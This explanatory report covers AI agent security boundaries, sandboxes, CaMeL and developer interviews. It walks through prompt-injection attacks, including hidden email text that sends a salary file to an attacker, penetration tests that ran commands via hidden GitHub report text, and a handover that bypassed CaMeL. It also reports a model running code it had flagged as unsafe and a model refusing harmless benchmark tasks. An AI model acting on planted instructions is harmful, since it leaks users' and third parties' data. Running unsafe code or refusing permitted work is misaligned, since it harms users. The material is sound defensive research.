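# Security architecture and capability investment in AI agent development

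## What a security boundary is and what it competes with

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent edits files or sends messages itself, so a mistake or a successful attack can take effect before anyone reviews the action.

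Companies that build agents allocate staff, computing power, time and default settings between capability and security. Capability investment goes toward features, autonomy and benchmark scores. Security work reduces what can go wrong, and much of it consists of building security boundaries. These are limits on what an agent can read, change or send, and software outside the model enforces them. This allocation involves a trade-off because developers do not yet know how to train the main weakness of agents out of the model, and many of the limits that contain this weakness also make an agent less useful.

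### An agent that reads email

A company employee might have an agent that can read her inbox, search her files and send messages in her name. She asks it to answer any routine messages. A new message from a stranger contains an instruction, hidden from her by the formatting, to find the latest salary file, send it to a given address and then carry on as normal.

The harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, passes the employee's request and the text of the emails to the model together. Nothing reliably marks which words are instructions and which are material to work on. If the model mistakes the hidden line for an instruction, it calls the search tool, and the harness runs the search and returns the salary file. The model then calls the send tool with the file attached, and the harness runs that call too. This is prompt injection, an attack in which the model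 mistakes text it was given to work on for an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives nearly the same example and attributes the attack to the lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

A model-level defence acts when the model reads the hidden line, using training or instructions meant to make the model itself refuse harmful or planted commands. Developers can train a model to rank its user's instructions above anything it finds in an email, for example. If the training works, the agent never searches for the file, but it does not always work. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an experiment in which attackers who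 kept adapting their wording succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against 12 defences. The developers of those defences had reported near-zero attack success rates on fixed test sets. Chatbot defences have done better. Anthropic's latest classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, withstood 1,700 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single wording that defeats all the safeguards. But those attempts sought forbidden answers, and Hayum and colleagues treat the classifiers as a method that developers still have to extend to planted commands.

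A security boundary acts later, after the model calls the send tool but before the message is sent. The harness looks up the recipient in a list of approved contacts, does not find the address, and blocks the message. This works even if the email has completely fooled the model, because the check is ordinary code and nothing written in the email can change how it runs.

Hayum and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent fixes its plan before it opens any mail: read Bob's email, write "I'll be at the meeting", and send the reply to Bob. Bob's email contains a hidden command to send the reply to an attacker instead, along with the user's calendar for the week. The command cannot add a step to the plan, but the agent must still take Bob's address from the email, and the command causes it to take the attacker's instead. A rule that restricts outgoing mail to known contacts or to addresses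 in the user's organisation blocks the message at the last step. Hayum and colleagues expect that most users will not write such rules, so they want developers to ship them as defaults. Some harms also give a rule little to check, because planted text that only distorts a summary the agent writes for its user involves no forbidden address.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. If the agent's sandbox contains only the folder of current correspondence, the agent cannot find the salary file. The sandbox does not stop the agent from attaching a private file in that folder to a message and sending it by the permitted route.

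Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent writing routine replies doesn't need access to the salary folder or permission to email unknown addresses. The Frontier Model Forum uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The theft of the salary file depends on all three. An agent that processes mail only from trusted senders, or writes only to approved recipients, gives an attacker far fewer opportunities. Least privilege is hard to apply because the access an agent needs changes during a task. Developers could grant each permission when a step requires it and withdraw it afterwards, but this works poorly for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

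A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The prompt would probably stop the theft if it named the salary file and the unknown address, but it might well not if it read "Send reply?" and was the twentieth of the morning. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions and presents 3 for approval, which they call an illusion of oversight. The prompt works as a security boundary if the harness triggers it before every message to a new address. If the model decides when to ask, the prompt depends on judgement that the attacker has just subverted.

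### Why flaws in the model are hard to patch

If an ordinary mail program sent attachments to the wrong person, a programmer would find the faulty lines, change them, and run a test to confirm the repair. Hayum and colleagues list several reasons this process fails for agents. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters, so nobody can specify it completely or test every case. Developers cannot trace a failure to a particular line of code. The only sign that an agent has been compromised may be a slightly wrong output, which is hard to tell from a legitimate one. The repair is retraining, after which the developer still cannot easily confirm that the flaw is gone or that the fix covers a reworded version of the attack.

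Even reproducing the fault can be difficult. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which the researchers ran each task five times. The same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions, and harmless rewording of a request could also change what it did. These failures occurred without an attacker. A security team therefore can't conclude much from one safe run after a fix.

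Hayum and colleagues quote the researcher Nicholas Carlini on the field that studies such attacks: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere." His summary is deliberately bleak, but his pessimism about relying on the model is now common. In January, the American standards institute, NIST (2026), asked how to secure agents, and *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 substantive replies. It reports a consensus that prompt injection through outside content is the leading threat and that model-level defences are insufficient. The set of controls that respondents recommended most often was least privilege, isolation and monitoring during operation. Several of the respondents sell such controls, but the technical argument does not depend on them, because a company can inspect and repair a recipient check like any other code.

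### What the two kinds of work compete for

Security and capability work compete most directly for engineers' time. An engineer who spends a week connecting an agent to a new calendar service could have spent it writing rules for the services the agent already has. The two also compete for computing power. Training a model against simulated attacks uses machines that could train it to complete longer tasks, and a test that runs every task five times takes about five times as much computing power as a test that runs each task once. Some defences need little extra computing power. Anthropic's newer classifiers added roughly 1 per cent to computing costs, according to Hayum and colleagues.

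Release dates are harder to observe from outside. The closest figures come from companies that use agents to develop software, rather than companies that build agents. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, in which 39 per cent of organisations blamed pressure to release quickly for security problems left unfixed before deployment. Thirty-five per cent cited fear of slowing development, and the two groups may overlap.

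Users can see a product's default settings and the features it gives up for security. SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI unveils Lockdown Mode to counter prompt attacks* (2026) reports that in February OpenAI gave ChatGPT an optional setting against prompt injection. The setting is a security boundary in the strict sense because it switches off tools that an attacker could use to extract data, even if the attacker has manipulated the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the setting disables agent mode and deep research and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI said that some risk of data theft remains. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls the setting "not necessary for most users". OpenAI therefore made separate allocation decisions when it built the boundary and when it left it off by default.

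No company publishes a full account of how it divides its effort, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so only partial measures are available.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers assigned to security | Where managers put people | Whether those people build boundaries or do other security work |
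| Share of computing power | How much training and testing goes to defence | How well the defence works; a cheap check may stop more than a costly training run |
| Delayed releases | That security held up a product at least once | What the company did with the time, and whether it had other reasons to wait |
| Default settings | The protection that most users have | What the protection cost to build |
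| Features withheld or removed | How much usefulness the company gave up | Whether security was the real reason |
| Outside tests, bug bounties, incidents | Flaws that somebody looked for and disclosed | Flaws that nobody looked for; a low count can mean little testing |

Outsiders can collect the last of these most easily. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records for each product whether the agent runs in a sandbox, who has tested it, and whether the developer tested the whole agent or only the model. For the email agent, a test of the model alone cannot show whether the harness would have blocked the salary file.

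Benchmark scores are the usual measure of capability, but they can mislead a buyer who takes them as a sign of security. The Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. An accuracy score also counts every failure the same, whether the agent returned a result in the wrong format or deleted a database.

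### Reasons to spend too little, and reasons not to

The salary file contains the details of colleagues who neither chose the agent nor paid for it. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and the seller has little reason to prevent it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the market failures that discourage spending on safety. The incentive weakens further when harm is delayed or hard to trace, and it remains unclear how well existing liability law fits AI. A company that holds back a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Buyers cannot easily see what they are paying for. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that if buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they pay only for the average,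 and good sellers withdraw. The paper covers agents that hire other agents, and reliability in general, but a company comparing two email agents is in a similar position, because a recipient check adds nothing to a sales demonstration. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a formal account of how such incentives pass along the supply chain.

The opposite case is that insecure agents are hard to sell. NIST warned in its request for information that unchecked security risks could undermine consumer confidence and curb adoption, and the Princeton University submission takes up that warning. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. Hayum and colleagues go further, writing that the barrier is increasingly "not capability but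 security", especially where an agent must read material from strangers. If they are right, a security boundary is part of what customers buy, and spending on it brings in revenue.

The support for this view is mostly the opinions of people who chose to answer a question about security. Actual purchases look less cautious. In a Palo Alto Networks survey reported by Help Net Security, 99 per cent of organisations already used agents in software development, although 40 per cent had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent had done. The Princeton University researchers offer a partial explanation. They say coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect. An agent that answers email unattended has no such reviewer, so its buyers have more reason to demand boundaries. They also have more to lose from those boundaries,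 because restricting what an agent can do may limit its usefulness, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes. With the recipient check switched on, the employee in the example would have to approve every new customer's address before the agent could write back.

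## How 35 developers at IBM ranked the risks of their agents

A product team with a release date to meet usually decides whether an email agent has a recipient check. In a study from June 2026, researchers interviewed 35 developers at IBM about how they make such decisions. All 35 were building agents for people to use directly, in fields such as customer support, banking and sales. Some were software developers, and others were research scientists, consultants or technical leads.

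The researchers recruited people who had already worked on the risks of their products, and they acknowledge that this group was probably unusually alert to risk. Several of the researchers also work for IBM. The developers may have spoken more freely to colleagues or avoided embarrassing their employer, and outsiders can't tell which. They also share IBM's clients, rules and legal advice. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how developers who took risk seriously reasoned about it, but they don't reliably show how common any view is.

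### Putting five risks in order

Before the interview, each developer chose three principles, such as privacy or reliability, and marked which risks under those principles applied to their own agent. The risks came from a published catalogue. The interviewer then presented five of the marked risks and asked the developer to rank them by importance and explain their choices for first and last.

Next, the developer picked one risk that the team had tried to reduce and placed it in the middle of a diagram shaped like a bow tie, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. The developer then added controls that kept a cause from leading to the risk, and controls that limited the damage afterwards. For the email agent, the stolen salary file would sit in the middle and the stranger's hidden instruction on the left, with the recipient check between them. A log for tracing the file after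 the theft would go on the right. The interviewer asked what had made each control difficult and what the team had given up for it.

Five considerations about consequences came up repeatedly when developers explained their rankings.

| What raised a risk's priority | Developers who raised it (of 35) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 | A team could not fix an output that it could not reproduce |
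| User adoption | 13 | An agent that repeated its own steps would frustrate users |
| Failures in live use | 12 | Wrong answers about credit cards could cost customers heavily |
| Regulation | 11 | Breaking the rules could bring fines or lawsuits |
| Business objectives | 9 | Clients worried about sharing ID numbers with outside tools |

These numbers count the developers who raised each theme, and one developer could raise several. They don't measure how much money or time went to each theme, so one that 9 developers mentioned may have received more money than one that 14 mentioned.

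Most of these considerations concern whether the product succeeds, and developers ranked security high when a failure would hurt the product. Sixteen developers included a leak of confidential information among their five risks, and 13 of them ranked a leak first. A company that leaks a client's data can lose the client. The catalogue's closest match to prompt injection, "Exploit trust mismatch", appeared on only six lists, and nobody ranked it first. Each list depended on the principles the developer had chosen beforehand, so these counts are rough indications. But they fit the researchers' conclusion that developers considered product and business risks before wider effects such as lost jobs and the privacy of end users.

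Developers also considered how ready they were to deal with a risk, and the researchers were surprised that not knowing how to solve a problem could raise its rank. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data high because an agent could leak data in many unpredictable ways and nobody fully understood how to prevent it. Others ranked a risk lower when the remedy looked simple. A low rank could therefore mean that little work remained, and a team might still address the risk it ranked last if the check took only an afternoon to write.

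Developers also ranked a risk lower when they were confident in their system. Fourteen judged how robust their model, tools and design already were. One worried little about faulty tool calls because, in this developer's experience, agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models", meaning that they no longer produce false or invented output. If that confidence is misplaced, the team has ranked a real risk too low.

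### Cost and unclear ownership

Ranking a risk highly did not guarantee that a team would address it. The most common obstacle was engineering effort, raised by 22 of the 35 developers. Teams have to add each control, such as a rule about which tools the agent may call or a filter on what it stores in memory, to an already complicated product and maintain it as new attacks appear. Twelve developers said that controls reduced performance, although the study did not measure this. One of them said of the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Ten said that risk work competed with other business priorities, and nine cited time pressure. Six mentioned the running cost of extra checks, which use computing power and slow the agent down. Developers found it hard to justify these definite drawbacks when the benefit was preventing an incident that might never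 have happened anyway.

Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks, either because another team had built the part in question or because they thought the problem lay outside their job. One worked on a product that combined agents from several teams, which made it hard to tell whose part had failed. Another's agent depended on a tool that a different team maintained. The tool's code contained a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority for them". The developer's own team had no authority over the code and had to look for a workaround. This is much like an externality within a single company, because the team that could fix the flaw had little reason to protect the team exposed to it.

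Some developers took responsibility only for risks within their own role. One, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, accepted the task of making its output as reproducible as possible but said that regulation was "not really my concern". Nine said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or clear responsibilities. The researchers suggest ways to motivate developers, such as sharing examples of products that a team had made safer, but say these work only if company leaders treat risk work as equal to commercial goals.

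### From a flexible agent to a fixed workflow

One developer in information technology said of the lack of experienced colleagues that "there's no one ready to take the responsibility". This developer's team gave up a fully adaptable design for its agent, which recommended steps to users and explained them, and built it as a predefined workflow.

In the adaptable design, the model decides what to look up, which tool to call next and when it has finished. In a workflow, developers fix the order of the steps in ordinary code, and the model does only the work inside each step. To diagnose a failing server, an adaptable agent might read the logs, find signs of a database problem, query the database, and then try something no developer had foreseen. A workflow might read the logs, compare them with known faults and recommend a repair, always in that order. The team can test each of the three steps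 and see which one failed. But the agent will miss any cause that the workflow doesn't examine.

The team also added a second model to check that the agent's explanation matched the steps it recommended. This validator had too little training in the subject to always tell whether they matched. Seventeen of the 35 developers had similar worries about inconsistent controls. Many of these controls ran on language models and were unpredictable in the same way as the agent. One developer called such a control "another point of failure". A fixed sequence of steps avoids this problem because ordinary code enforces the sequence.

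Fifteen developers limited their agents' adaptability with predetermined actions, fixed response formats or similar restrictions. Eight limited their agents' tools or how the agents could use them, and five gave their agents narrower or easier goals. Seven required a person to confirm or revise the agents' actions, for example before an agent ran a function that deleted a policy. The study's central finding is that developers often reduced risk by making their products less agentic, which removed some of the autonomy and flexibility that had been the reason for building an agent.

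Some controls removed less capability. One developer's agent could query a sales database and search the web, but the team never let it combine the two when the database held confidential data. This rule blocked one way for data to leave while letting the agent keep both tools. Another team made its agent's actions reversible so that mistakes would do less harm. This doesn't work for every action, since nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it.

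Fixed workflows are also common outside this group. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, and 68 per cent of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Two of the researchers work at IBM Research, but the teams ranged from start-ups to global companies, so the preference for workflows does not seem limited to IBM. The data date from April to November 2025, and developers may let newer models run for longer.

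The main motive in that study was reliability. Interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they said followed implicitly from the design, for instance because an agent could read data but not change it. In the survey, 38 per cent ranked core technical performance as their top priority, against 17 per cent for compliance and 3 per cent for governance. Core technical performance includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, so these respondents were not necessarily putting new features first. But designing a workflow for reliability limits an attacker only where the same design choices also improve security.

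Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a set plan. That team confined the agent to a sandbox and ran rigorous automated checks on its work. According to Pan and colleagues, coding agents like this one are a rare case in which software can check the results quickly, by compiling the code and running tests. An agent that handles insurance claims may get no such feedback until a claim fails weeks later. A sandbox can therefore let a team keep its agent's autonomy, but it is easier to rely on when the team can also check the agent's output.

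### Developers who work alone

Independent developers have no other team to wait for. In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China who had built agents on their own initiative, alone or in small groups. Most were recruited through the social network Rednote and the messaging service WeChat. They included students, teachers and engineers, and they built agents for fields such as education, health care and finance. Only one of the 28 had a background in security or privacy.

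Ten of the 28 developers used fixed workflows, mainly because hallucinations made their agents unpredictable. Developers at IBM chose the same remedy, also mostly for reliability. Nine of the 28 postponed security work until their product grew or faced a concrete threat. Nine developers cited shortages of time, money or computing power, so several had little choice about postponing it.

Independent developers at first accepted responsibility for security because nobody else was there to take it. But ten passed part of it to the companies that supplied their models and servers, or to their users. One said of data on outside services, "If it is on their platforms or cloud services, then that's their problems". Yet 21 of the 28 rarely read a supplier's privacy policy or similar documents before connecting to its service, and six skipped their own checks because they assumed that reputable services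 were secure. Developers also complained that platforms used registration agreements to push liability back onto them. This gap in ownership between developer and supplier resembles the one IBM's developers described between teams.

Only one of the 28 raised prompt injection without being asked about it, although eight recognised that people could attack their agents with crafted text. One had seen such an attack, in which a digital presenter started to meow after a viewer commented that it was a cat and should meow 100 times.

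The IBM developers seem better informed than the independent developers, partly because the studies used different methods. The IBM developers chose from a catalogue that already described attacks on agents, whereas Zhang and colleagues avoided technical terms until participants had described threats in their own words. But method does not explain the whole difference. Even when the interviewers asked directly, eleven of the independent developers did not know about threats such as model evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input so that a model misjudges it.

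The independent developers also faced less outside pressure. At IBM, 11 of the 35 developers gave risks higher priority because of regulation. Of the 28 independent developers, 11 said their products received little or no legal or regulatory auditing, largely because they distributed the products through informal groups instead of the main app stores. Like the IBM study, the study of independent developers relies on volunteers describing their own work, and the researchers suspect that their volunteers were more engaged than most.

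### What happened when testers attacked two products

A developer can describe a control in good faith without knowing whether it works. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports penetration tests of two proprietary agent products, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The testers, all from IBM Research, carried out both tests in 2025 and then asked the development teams which protections they had relied on. The testers do not name the company or companies behind the products.

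The first product helped programmers fix faults in code on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss problems with it. When a project's owner tagged a problem report, the product read the report and a copy of the code, located the fault and suggested a fix. If the owner had enabled editing, a second stage wrote the change. The stages ran in a fixed order, much like the workflows that the interviewed developers preferred.

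The attack succeeded even though the workflow fixed the order of the stages, because the tools inside each stage were still powerful enough for an attacker to misuse. Someone without permission to change the code could file a report containing instructions that were invisible on the page but present in the text the assistant read. The testers used such reports to distort the assistant's repairs and to run their own commands on the computer that hosted it. From there they could reach stored copies of other projects.

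The development team had relied on three protections. It treated the owner's tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", although the owner could not see the hidden instructions. It also restricted the assistant to commands that the agent needed to perform well, based on those it had often used in benchmark tests, but some of these had little-known features that could start other programs. Finally, the team trusted cloud infrastructure that had safely hosted ordinary applications. The infrastructure's monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious commands came from a trusted internal service.

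The second product let customers build their own agents and included a tool that ran any program they wrote. Its developers saw it as a place to experiment and expected customers to add protections before using an agent for serious work. When the testers asked for code to take control of the host environment, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging feature could also run code without involving the model. The environment placed no limits on outgoing connections, and data from one session remained available later, so one customer might be able to read another's data.

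The two tests show that company security reviews can miss basic flaws, and that a human approval or a list of allowed commands can look like a security boundary without being one, though two tests cannot show how many products have such flaws. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted and keeping detailed logs of what the agent does. For the GitHub assistant, treating code as untrusted would mean running it in a sandbox that can connect only to approved addresses, limiting access to the project that the current report concerns, and checking each command before it runs. Teams had seldom blocked an agent's actions in advance, because this could hinder its performance.

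The testers want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that a team can add to a product with a simple call. They do not expect every developer to become a security expert. Ready-made sandboxes would save product teams some of the engineering work that 22 of the IBM developers complained about, as long as someone maintained them.

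## What a boundary costs in task performance: CaMeL and the Claude Code sandbox

Twelve of the IBM developers said that controls made their agents perform worse, but the study did not measure the loss. Other researchers measured it for CaMeL, a design that limits how the text of an email or web page can influence what an agent does, and found that agents with CaMeL completed clearly fewer tasks. Anthropic, however, reports that the sandbox around Claude Code, its coding agent, let the agent work longer without asking its user for permission. The results differ largely because CaMeL controls where each piece of data may go, while the sandbox controls only which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

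### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. It extends a proposal Willison made in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). He suggested dividing an agent between two language models, a planner that can use tools but never receives untrusted text and a reader that processes the text but has no tools.

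CaMeL's planner receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and uses them to write a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When a step depends on what an email means, the program passes the email to the reader, which returns an answer such as a name or a draft reply. The interpreter stores this answer as a variable and passes it to later steps without ever showing it to the planner.

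For the employee who asks her agent to answer routine messages, a simplified program might look like this:

```
for message in get_new_messages():
    answer = ask_reader("Is this routine? If so, draft a reply.", message)
    if answer.is_routine:
        send_email(recipient=message.sender, body=answer.draft)
```

The reader still receives the stranger's email, and the hidden line may well corrupt its output. But the reader can only return text, and the program has no step that searches for files, so the agent never opens the salary file.

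Separating the two models doesn't protect the data that the program handles. When the agent has to take Bob's address from his email, text planted in the email can still make the model that reads it return the attacker's address instead. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this gap in Willison's proposal and closed it with provenance labels, which they call capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, says these labels record a value's sources and who may read it. An address extracted from an email inherits the email's label, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.

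Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and the labels on its data against a policy. A policy for sending email might allow only trusted recipients. The interpreter would then block the message to the attacker's address or ask the employee to approve it. Checking only the recipient's address would let the salary file go to any trusted recipient, so the policy can also check whether the recipient is allowed to read an attached file.

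Planted text can still distort a draft reply, or make the reader classify a complaint as routine so that the program takes the wrong one of its existing branches. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, along with the risk that users who face constant requests for approval will stop reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

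### Tasks lost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent works with simulated office, chat, banking and travel accounts. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. Researchers first run the tasks without an attack and count how many the agent completes. They then plant instructions in the material that the agent's tools return, such as an email or a web page, and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. They need both counts because a defence could stop every attack by preventing the agent from doing anything.

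*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance loss in CaMeL's original tests as comparatively modest. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a less favourable result from a later test of the released CaMeL software on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. CaMeL's developers might have got a better result, because the SecureClaw team had to adapt the software to its test setup and had an interest in the outcome.

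Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, also measured how much it reduces performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. One task is to identify which of a chiller's sensors could help detect an overheating compressor. A coordinating agent divides each task among four specialist agents, and in this test every agent ran CaMeL. Across 112 tasks and five models, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies an average of about 27 points for the other three.

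These figures leave out part of the performance loss because the researchers ran CaMeL without policy checks. Without them, planted text still can't add a step to an agent's program, but an attacker can substitute an address. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning the checks on halved CaMeL's task completion in AgentDojo's banking suite. That suite has only 16 ordinary tasks, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

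CaMeL also needs more computing power. The cost of running a task depends largely on the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared defences on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. A company could reduce the cost by using a smaller model as the reader, since extracting an address is easier than planning a task. Willison adds that such a reader might run on the user's own computer, which would keep private emails away from the company that supplies the planner.

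Most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw occurred because CaMeL's planner commits to a program before it has seen any data. If a customer's email asks for the current price list, an ordinary agent can read the request, find the list and attach it. CaMeL can do this only if the planner anticipated that a message might ask for a file. The planner must also write code to handle each tool's output without having seen an example, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool. In some maintenance tasks, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones. The coordinating agent's program didn't check the dates, so it continued with the wrong data.

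Part of this loss in task performance looks hard to avoid. The customer's request for a price list and the stranger's request for the salary file are both instructions that arrive in an email, and an agent flexible enough to follow the first is exposed to the second. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) found that attacks succeeded far more often when users left the choice of action to the content the agent would read, as in a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox. A fixed program is also least suitable for requests of this kind.

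### Attacks stopped

To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that several agents shared the tools, and ran 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
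| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite probably reflects limited capability rather than resistance to attacks, since a model that fails most ordinary tasks will also fail many of the attacker's. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

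GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without an added defence, so these figures give a company using it no reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against inferring general resistance from this result, because attackers in a large public competition succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model they tried. Ma and colleagues built software that rewrites planted instructions after seeing which ones succeed. One filter, PIGuard, had blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28 per cent of the rewritten ones succeeded. Five defences had almost entirely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, but only Progent also withstood the rewritten ones. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls from outside the model.

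Every attack that got past CaMeL exploited a handover between agents. In a demonstration, the researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator passed the summary to a second agent for sending. The second agent treated everything it received from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted had no effect once the text moved from one agent to the next.

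The researchers fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. No attack then succeeded on any of the five models. The fix lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### Whether CaMeL has become cheaper

The loss in task performance has probably shrunk since 2025, but the evidence comes from different designs and benchmarks rather than from repeated tests of one system. Stronger models lose fewer tasks, presumably because they write programs that cover more possible situations, although the pattern isn't perfectly consistent in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. A loss of 13 points is still large for a product team that competes on its agent's capabilities.

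Garby and colleagues built an agent whose policy checks reduce task performance less than CaMeL's do. With its checks on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The researchers also found gaps in the way CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and changes the mark only if the secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the mark keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues prove mathematically that their own language prevents such leaks, and they had a computer check the proof.

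SecureClaw recovers lost tasks differently. It lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as ordinary agents do, and applies its controls as the agent works. This allowed it to complete twice as many tasks as CaMeL in a test by SecureClaw's developers, although a few attacks got through.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents, which then used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Adding a check that compared the judgements of two models raised this to 6.57 times. Even then, some deceptive images on the screen got past the models meant to verify what it showed.

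Developers can also weaken a boundary too much in trying to preserve task performance. *INFUSE* (2026) used CaMeL's central idea, a policy drawn only from the user's request, to control the commands that an agent typed into a computer. The agents lost fewer tasks than with Progent, the other control in the test, but the paper found no clear reduction in successful attacks. It cautions that this result applies to its simplified version and not to CaMeL as a whole.

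### How the Claude Code sandbox reduces interruptions

Claude Code writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. By default it can read files, but it needs permission to change a file or run most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that these requests slow programmers down and lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. In a later post, Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of a coding agent's requests are presumably harmless. But someone used to approving nearly every request is badly prepared to notice a harmful one.

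In October 2025 Anthropic released a sandbox that replaces many of the prompts with two limits that the operating system enforces. The first lets the agent read and change files in the current project folder but prevents it from changing files elsewhere. The second sends all network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses. If the agent tries to reach a new address, the user gets a prompt. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts.

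The sandbox needs to restrict both files and network access. If it restricted only files, an agent hijacked by planted text could still send a programmer's access keys to an attacker. If it restricted only the network, the agent could alter files outside the project, escape the sandbox and regain unrestricted network access.

This kind of boundary can give an agent more autonomy because it reduces the harm a bad command can do. Suppose Claude Code is about to run a test it has written. Without a sandbox, the test could delete the user's documents or send them to a stranger, so the user should review it first. Inside the sandbox, the test can do little damage outside the project folder, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of the project, so Claude Code can run the test without asking.

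Anthropic says that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, and the post doesn't say how many people it covers or what work they were doing. The figure measures only interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether Claude Code completed more tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the losses measured for CaMeL.

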